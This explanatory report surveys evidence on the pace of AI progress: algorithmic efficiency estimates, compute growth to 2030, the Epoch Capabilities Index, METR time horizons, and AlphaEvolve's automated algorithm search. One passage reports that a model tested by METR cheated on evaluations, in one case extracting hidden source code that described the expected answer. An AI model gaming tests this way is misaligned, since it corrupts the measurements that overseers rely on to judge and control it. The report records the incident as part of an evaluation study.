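|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.5x–64x | Pre-training |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 2x–40x | Mostly pre-training |
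| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 2x–50x | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10x | 2x–50x | All training |
| MIRI | 20x | 2x–200x | Catch-up only |

The estimates all put efficiency growth at several-fold a year but agree on little else. Ho says his own 10x estimate could change from one day to the next. The studies also share some weaknesses, such as guessed compute figures and almost no public data on post-training, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were fully independent. It seems reasonable to use 3x a year as a cautious figure for pre-training and to check whether any conclusion still holds at a higher one.

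### Better data or better algorithms

If efficiency had grown 10x a year, it would have increased a millionfold in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

Better data may account for much of the difference, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Early developers trained models on raw web pages. Later developers filter the pages heavily, mix sources carefully, and add text written by other models for the tasks they care about. These changes count as "algorithmic" progress in the studies above because they produce a better model with the same compute. But Millidge also sees signs that algorithms themselves have begun to contribute more, including new designs at DeepSeek and Google and a new optimizer (the rule that turns a model's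 mistakes into adjustments) called Muon.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published recipe for building and training a model from each year between 2019 and 2025, and a public collection of training text from each of the same years. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations each, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

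If the two gains were independent in compute terms, they would multiply to about 44-fold. The measured gain from changing both was 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the two improvements seem to partly overlap, at least on these benchmarks.

Patel and Han's experiment gives good evidence that data matters a great deal in small models, but they don't conclude that work on models was unimportant. The shares could look quite different at the frontier. Many improvements to model design are meant to stop large training runs from breaking down, so they bring little benefit in small ones. Well-chosen data may help less in large runs, because a big model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. The experiment also leaves out synthetic text and reinforcement learning.

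### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the 2024 estimate, which implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They began with a small modern transformer, the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots, and reversed its improvements one at a time. They put back older versions of:

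- the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies at each layer
- the method of encoding the order of the words
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are as training goes on
- the optimizer

Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than 1.5-fold. The team also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of model that reads text one token at a time. Moving from the LSTM to the modern transformer reduced compute 7.9-fold at this scale, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding generous published estimates for things the team hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of roughly 290-fold unexplained.

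They then trained both types of model at sizes up to about 29 million parameters. After subtracting the floor, the remaining loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, cutting the remaining loss by 10% takes about 3.1 times the compute for a transformer and about 4.8 times for an LSTM, so each further 10% cut widens the transformer's compute advantage by about half. In the measured results, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times to reach a better one.

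By contrast, reversing four of the later improvements to the transformer together barely changed its exponent. Those improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale the team tested.

Extending the curves to about 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. This is the product of a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from replacing Kaplan's division of compute between model size and data with Hoffmann's, and a gain of about 2.6-fold from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose benefits grow with compute, account for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

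On this account, much of the steady, exponential improvement in year-by-year measurements of efficiency came from using two discoveries at ever larger scales, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. The measured rate also depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. One example is a series of transformers that grow every year and use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but they keep a constant 2-fold advantage over ordinary transformers.

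The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the team extrapolated their curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or nearly 36,000-fold, even with curves that still fit the measured results at 10^16 operations. Developers have spent years tuning transformers but not large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better. The direction of the effect is fairly clear in these small experiments, but the 88% is a rough estimate.

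If gains depend on scale, small experiments can mislead researchers in either direction. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute was roughly right for models of the size his team had trained, but by 2023 following it would have wasted nearly three quarters of a typical budget. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. The opposite mistake is harder to catch. An idea like the transformer may look only modestly better in a small test, or even worse, and a laboratory that can't afford a larger test may drop it.

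### What a slowdown in compute would do

If physical compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add up to about 1.18 orders of magnitude a year (0.70 + 0.48).

If spending on the largest training run stopped growing, better chips would still let the same money buy more compute each year. Epoch AI's recent estimate of that improvement is 49% a year and its older one is about 30%, so 1.4-fold is a fair middle value. If algorithmic efficiency kept growing 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, or 0.62 orders of magnitude. A capability that rises with the logarithm of effective compute would then improve at about half its former speed.

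If algorithmic progress were 10x a year instead of 3x, the compute slowdown would reduce the total from 1.70 to 1.15 orders of magnitude, or by only about a third. A compute slowdown reduces overall progress less when more of the past progress came from algorithms, provided the algorithms keep improving.

They might not, because researchers need compute to find them. Whitfill and colleagues model this with a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

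dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much more experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency.

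The last row of the table below applies this rule. Growth of 1.4x a year is about a fifth as fast as growth of 5x a year, measured in orders of magnitude, so algorithmic progress also slows to about a fifth of its former rate.

| Scenario | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 5x | 3x | 15x | 1.18 |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 1.4x | 3x | 4.2x | 0.62 |
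| Both slow in proportion | 1.4x | 1.26x | 1.8x | 0.25 |

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. If past trends continued, an AI system would complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability by 2029, but with the slowdown it would take until 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Some limited evidence fits the model. Within two families of openly available AI systems, the logarithm of task length rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. But the model leaves out researchers' labour, so it overstates the delay if better or more numerous researchers, human or artificial, can make progress without more chips. A developer could also protect its experiments from the slowdown for a while by giving them a larger share of its chips.

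Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another way algorithmic progress could slow. If an innovation saves more compute at larger scales, the savings stop growing when training runs stop growing, even if laboratories have plenty of chips for experiments. Compute growth then contributes to the 15-fold figure both directly and through efficiency. Ho thinks this account fits the most recent progress poorly, because models improved without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation. On present evidence, the second row is probably too optimistic for a long slowdown, while the third relies on the strong assumption that only compute limits research.

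### Whether compute growth can last until 2030

The argument for a slowdown is that OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world does. Epoch AI estimates that together they had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. That supply is already growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

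Once the leading companies have used up this headroom, global investment in AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute, even allowing for better chips. This investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

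Factories may also become a limit. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) guessed that AI chips took up about 15% of the world's chip-making capacity. That leaves room for fewer than three doublings before the industry has to build more factories. Prices already show some strain. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30% a year.

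The case for continued growth depends on the same headroom and on revenue. Less than half of the world's AI compute probably went to the five best-equipped frontier developers at the end of 2025, so they can outgrow the industry for a few more years by outbidding other users. They have the money to do so. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so they could still start building much of the capacity for 2028 in 2026. Epoch AI says on its dashboard that the trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030", though it gives no argument there.

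The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, calculates that if training compute kept growing 5-fold a year until 2030, training runs would then use about 3,000 times as much compute as in 2025. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, such a run would cost about 500 times as much as one in 2025. Known construction plans seem to imply slower growth in compute. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times as many as Colossus 2 had in late 2026. Developers can make up part of the difference by training for longer or across several sites, but they can't do that indefinitely.

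On these figures, rapid growth for another two or three years is plausible. Sustaining the 5x rate until 2030 would take an economic boom that the evidence does not yet show. Even if spending stopped growing, progress could continue, because a constant budget still adds chips to the world's stock every year and each generation is better than the last. Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow around 2029 and thought AI progress might take another two or three years to slow.

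## What measured capability looks like over time

Forecasts about chips and budgets describe the inputs to AI progress. To tell whether progress itself is speeding up or slowing down, researchers need a measure of capability that works for both old and new models. Single benchmarks rarely last long enough, since Epoch AI estimates that they tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then all score near the maximum, and their scores no longer show which is more capable.

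Two measures cover longer periods. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) follows a nearly straight line, while the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is growing exponentially.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The score it expects from a model on a benchmark is:

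expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The table below uses a steepness of 0.2.

| Capability minus difficulty | −20 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Ten extra points of capability add 38 percentage points to a benchmark score in the middle of the range but only 10 at either end. Steady growth in capability therefore produces an S-curve on every benchmark. Steep benchmarks saturate quickly, as Epoch AI points out, while shallow ones can distinguish between models over a wider range of capability.

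A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose an old model took only an easy exam, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The program can use the third model's two scores to estimate how much harder the hard exam is, and then compare the old model with the new one. Epoch AI calls this stitching benchmarks together.

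By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Like the Celsius scale, the ECI has no true zero, but if the formula is right, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the model's starting score. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, ten more points multiply the odds by about 7.

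In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The trend is nearly linear, apart from the speedup in 2024.

Whether the line is straight also depends on the formula. Someone could stretch the top of the scale and redraw every benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores would be exactly the same, but the line would curve upwards. A single number also doesn't show differences between skills, so Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

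### Measuring difficulty with a stopwatch

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and rewriting a financial testing tool to run much faster on a graphics chip takes about eight hours.

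METR then works in three steps, which it describes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It gives each task to an AI agent six times and scores the results automatically.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

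The curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the time horizon and b is the steepness. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was about five times shorter than at 50%, which implies that b is about 0.86. On this curve, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

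The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

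In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons. The first five rows below come from that update, and the last two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
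| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | |

That is at least eight doublings in about three years, or one every four and a half months. The exact rate depends on the years included and, to a lesser extent, the tasks.

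| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Yearly growth, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

(The 2019 figure in the third column uses old estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not test again.)

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. According to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, that is about a month of progress, so the trend clearly still holds. But the January figures above are slightly too high for the newest models, and the fastest doubling time is probably a little too short. Later estimates are mostly near four months, or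 about 8x a year.

### Why one line is straight and the other exponential

If you take the logarithms of the human time and the horizon, METR's formula becomes the same as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. Both teams borrowed from item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers use to compare pupils who answered different questions. Epoch AI estimates the difficulties from the models' scores, whereas METR gets them by timing people.

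The ECI corresponds to the logarithm of METR's horizon, and both have risen in a roughly straight line. METR publishes the horizon itself, in minutes and hours, so its curve is exponential.

The two measures agree, by rough arithmetic. The ECI rises about 15 points a year. A doubling time of four months gives three doublings a year, so each doubling corresponds to about 5 points, or 3.6 with METR's fastest doubling time of 89 days. Before the bend in 2024, the ECI rose about 8 points a year, and METR's long-run trend has just under two doublings a year, which gives about 4 points per doubling. The number of points per doubling therefore stayed similar while both measures sped up. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives the same rule of thumb of about five points per doubling for the 80% horizon.

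Because the two trends agree, it is less likely that either comes from a quirk in one organisation's tests. The agreement is weaker evidence that AI in general is improving this quickly, because both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

### Whether progress has sped up

The bend in 2024 could be real or could come from a few lucky data points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for it on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and two indexes built for the study, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

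They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, and another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Others bent upwards to varying degrees, the most extreme being a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Because the curves were fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, an exponential curve means that the horizon's growth rate is itself growing exponentially.

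A curve with more adjustable constants can nearly always fit past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to the early data, checked its errors over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated. They also tried four ways of choosing which models to include, and the main conclusions held for all four.

Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. Across those three, the two-line version predicted best. Reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of setting. But the WeirdML data included only about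 a year of models from before reasoning training, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

The researchers warn that progress may not have sped up as much in areas where answers are hard to check. Laboratories have targeted programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning.

The study is good evidence that the pace changed around 2024, but much weaker evidence about what comes next. On any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. The two lines imply that progress will continue at its new speed until somebody finds another method as important as reasoning training, while an upward-bending curve implies that the pace will keep rising without such a discovery.

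Internal company figures published since then suggest steady or faster growth. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only slightly above Epoch AI's 14, and the two figures cover different periods. Anthropic's internal version has sped up more, rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to a METR estimate reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

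### How well METR's trend holds up

The time horizon gets most of the attention because hours are easier to grasp than index points. It has several weaknesses, some of which affect the level of the curve and others its slope.

Errors in the human times mostly affect the level of the curve. METR's contractors were skilled but new to each project, and Kwa and colleagues found that they took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. METR therefore compares its tasks to the work of a new hire. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would also be ten times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. At one doubling every four months, the curve would reach each horizon about 13 months too early.

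METR also treats the human times as exact, although some rest on very few attempts and others are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the measured times for long tasks are too short, and METR's estimate of horizon growth is too low.

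The lack of long tasks is more serious. Even the enlarged suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them. To find a 50% point, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails. Once a model can do nearly everything in the suite, there are too few failures to constrain the long end of the curve, and a few broken tasks or lucky successes can move the horizon by hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview's is in that range. METR's suite can therefore saturate like any other benchmark, but the estimated horizon becomes erratic instead of levelling off as ordinary benchmark scores do near 100%.

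The trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its task suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell 35% and 57%. Lower early values and higher later ones made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Cheating is a newer difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, so METR could not get one dependable number.

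### The choice of 50%

METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest point on the curve to estimate, though few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their tasks. Estimating a 99% horizon would require a large number of very short tasks, and a handful of faulty ones would ruin the estimate.

METR says its 50% and 80% time horizons follow very similar trends. Readers of the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* were less sure in early 2026. One pointed out that the 80% horizon had barely moved for a while after GPT-4, then risen quickly, and seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3, while the 50% horizon kept accelerating. If that divergence was real, models were getting better at occasionally finishing long tasks without getting much more reliable on shorter ones. Another reader suspected that the recent 50% estimates were noisy, and said that some METR staff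 did too.

Naam thinks the problem is much worse. He calculates from the companies' internal data that AI agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that the horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores are 41 and 33 times too long. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

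He is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of a company's ordinary work. But the difference between outside contractors and people who know the project accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, which leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 8 to explain. The claim about slow growth also depends on the 80% success bar. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March, and on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, the horizon at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to agents over those months, so neither trend is very firm.

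METR has since tried to make its tests more like real research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the measure, published in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), based on a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

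These results fit Epoch AI's warning about work that is hard to check, but they show ability at only one date, and models can be poor at a skill while improving quickly. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at similar rates on both.

### Why early data can't rule out an S-curve

METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is a sensible reason to use the curve to describe the data so far, but a poor reason to expect the trend to continue, because an S-curve barely differs from an exponential until late.

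Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000. The table compares it with an exponential with the same starting value and initial growth rate.

| Doublings of the exponential | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 1,000 | 7.9 | 31 | 204 | 506 | 804 |
| Shortfall | 1% | 3% | 20% | 51% | 80% |

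After five doublings, the S-curve is 3% below the exponential, a gap no existing test of AI could detect. After eight, the gap is 20%, which is about the size of METR's March correction and much smaller than the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon could have been more than twice the estimate. After ten, the S-curve is half as high as the exponential.

GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview are about eight doublings apart. A ceiling 1,000 times higher than GPT-4's horizon would be 58 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. There is no particular reason to expect a ceiling there, and the recent speed-up counts against this exact curve, but the horizons alone can't rule it out. METR says of its own data that when only the left side of an S-curve is available, tiny changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings.

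So choosing between an exponential and an S-curve has to depend mostly on what is known about the causes of the growth, such as the supply of chips, the returns to reinforcement learning and the number of methods still undiscovered.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. He and his co-authors built this into *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025.

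One of their arguments is that if later doublings of task length require fewer new skills than earlier ones, each should take less time. Going from one-minute to one-hour tasks requires new skills, such as planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them, but someone who can carry out a one-year project already has nearly everything needed for a two-year project. The other argument is that AI systems will increasingly speed up AI research.

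Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference that is hard to notice. The first ten take 26 months instead of 40. Infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months (4 / 0.1), so the horizon would become infinite in a little over three years. That would mean task length had stopped being an obstacle, which isn't absurd in itself. But the forecast is extremely sensitive to the 10% figure, which nobody can measure well from a dozen models.

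The argument about skills is plausible for work that divides into steps with clear results. It is less convincing for long projects where the hard part is choosing what to do and a mistake may take months to discover. METR's results on judgement suggest that the ability to finish long programming tasks doesn't automatically bring the ability to make those choices well.

The record so far is mixed. METR's estimates of the doubling time get shorter as the window moves later, from 197 days to 131 to 89. Either faster-than-exponential growth or a single change of pace in 2024 would produce this pattern. In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbola, but that analysis ended in March 2025, before most of the fast growth.

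People have also dismissed the idea of faster-than-exponential progress too early. When METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*, which had forecast four hours by the end of the year. The commenter could not see how a model eight times better would arrive in time. No such model arrived by then, but Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the forecast was off by only a few months. Part of the increase came from METR changing its tasks.

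In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that the AI Futures Project and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano both updated their forecasts towards shorter timelines in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models strengthens the case for continuing acceleration, but outsiders are least able to check those models.

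### The case for a slowdown

*METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, makes the opposite case clearly. Its author puts recent growth at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024, and thinks reinforcement learning caused the increase. Like Ord, the author thinks developers will soon run out of cheap ways to multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning, and so expects growth to fall back towards a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027.

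Such a slowdown would not undo the gains. After two years, doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven leaves the horizon about ten times longer. The author also admits that the fast growth counts against part of the argument. Horizons grew much faster in 2024 and 2025 even though compute did not, so progress may depend less on compute than people had assumed, and another new method that needs little compute could sustain the fast growth.

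Little in the 2026 data looks like a slowdown yet. Claude Mythos Preview was at or above the trend in the spring, the companies' internal indices were rising at least as fast as before, and METR still found exponential growth on some capabilities in November. This is evidence against the earliest version of the forecast. It doesn't count against Ord's version, in which the slowdown starts in 2027, or against a later slowdown caused by limits on chips and money.

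A return to the old pace would also take a while to notice. Over six months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 with a four-month doubling time and 1.8 with a seven-month one. These differ by a factor of about 1.6, which is well within the error on a single model, since the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. The two paths would take about a year to differ by more than a factor of 2.3. If growth slowed at the start of 2027, METR's horizons might not clearly show it until 2028, unless its new long tasks reduce the error.

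## How AI systems find and improve algorithms

AI systems now work directly on one of those causes, the supply of new methods. Most systems that do this run the same loop. A program proposes a change to existing code, runs the changed code and scores it. It keeps the best versions, proposes changes to those, and repeats until time or money runs out. The part that does the scoring, called the evaluator, determines what counts as an improvement.

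The loop is much older than language models, but early versions changed code more or less at random, so most of the variants were broken or pointless. Language models are trained on a lot of code, so they can suggest changes that a programmer might try. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), an early success, evolved a single Python function, usually 10 to 20 lines long, to construct new mathematical objects or find better rules of thumb. It needed millions of samples from a small language model, and larger models didn't help.

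Such a loop automates two of the five choices in a research project, the ideas and the experiments. People usually still choose the goal, and they settle much of the judging in advance by writing the evaluator. They also decide how much to spend and which parts of the code may change (the search space).

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can change whole files of several hundred lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a user has to supply a complete starting program, with markers around the blocks that the system may change, and an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The starting program may be very crude. Users can also add background such as equations or research papers.

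Each round then goes as follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with some earlier programs and their scores, and puts them all into a prompt.
2. A language model suggests edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to replace it with.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
4. The new program and its score go into the database.

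In one illustration, the current program trains an image classifier that gets 86.2% of images right. The model generates a new version with a larger network and a different optimizer, and the evaluator trains it and compares its accuracy with the current version's.

AlphaEvolve used two models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for many suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The evaluator can work in stages, so that a quick test eliminates bad programs before slower tests run. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the current best, because a search that refines only its best candidate tends to stop improving.

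The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) the schoolbook way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Some later methods used fewer than 49, but they either didn't work recursively on larger matrices or worked only in unusual number systems. AlphaEvolve found a recursive method for matrices of complex numbers that takes 48.

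AlphaEvolve did so indirectly. The researchers gave it a standard program that searches for multiplication methods by gradually adjusting numbers, and AlphaEvolve improved that program. The evaluator ran each version on several matrix sizes from different random starting points. It scored each version by the lowest number of multiplications achieved and how often the version achieved it. It also rounded every number in a candidate method to the nearest whole or half number to ensure that the method was exact. Google DeepMind (2025) counts 15 successive changes between the starting program and the improved one, including changes to the optimizer and to the penalty for wrong answers.

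| Matrices multiplied | Fewest multiplications before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |

Saving one multiplication in 49 cuts the total by about 2%. The saving compounds when a program splits a large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, then splits each block the same way, and so on. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it reaches about 12%. But multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the new method is no practical help with the real numbers used in training language models, and this mathematical discovery has little direct effect on the cost of AI.

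Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Outsiders have since reproduced some of this performance. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

The gains in Google's own computing matter more for the curve of AI progress. AlphaEvolve improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, simplified a circuit in its AI chips and sped up some of the code that trains and runs Gemini. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes DeepMind's figures for one kernel, a small piece of code that runs constantly during training. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an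 infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

A 1% saving on a frontier training run is a lot of money, but it is small compared with the usual pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it grows by 1% about every three days.

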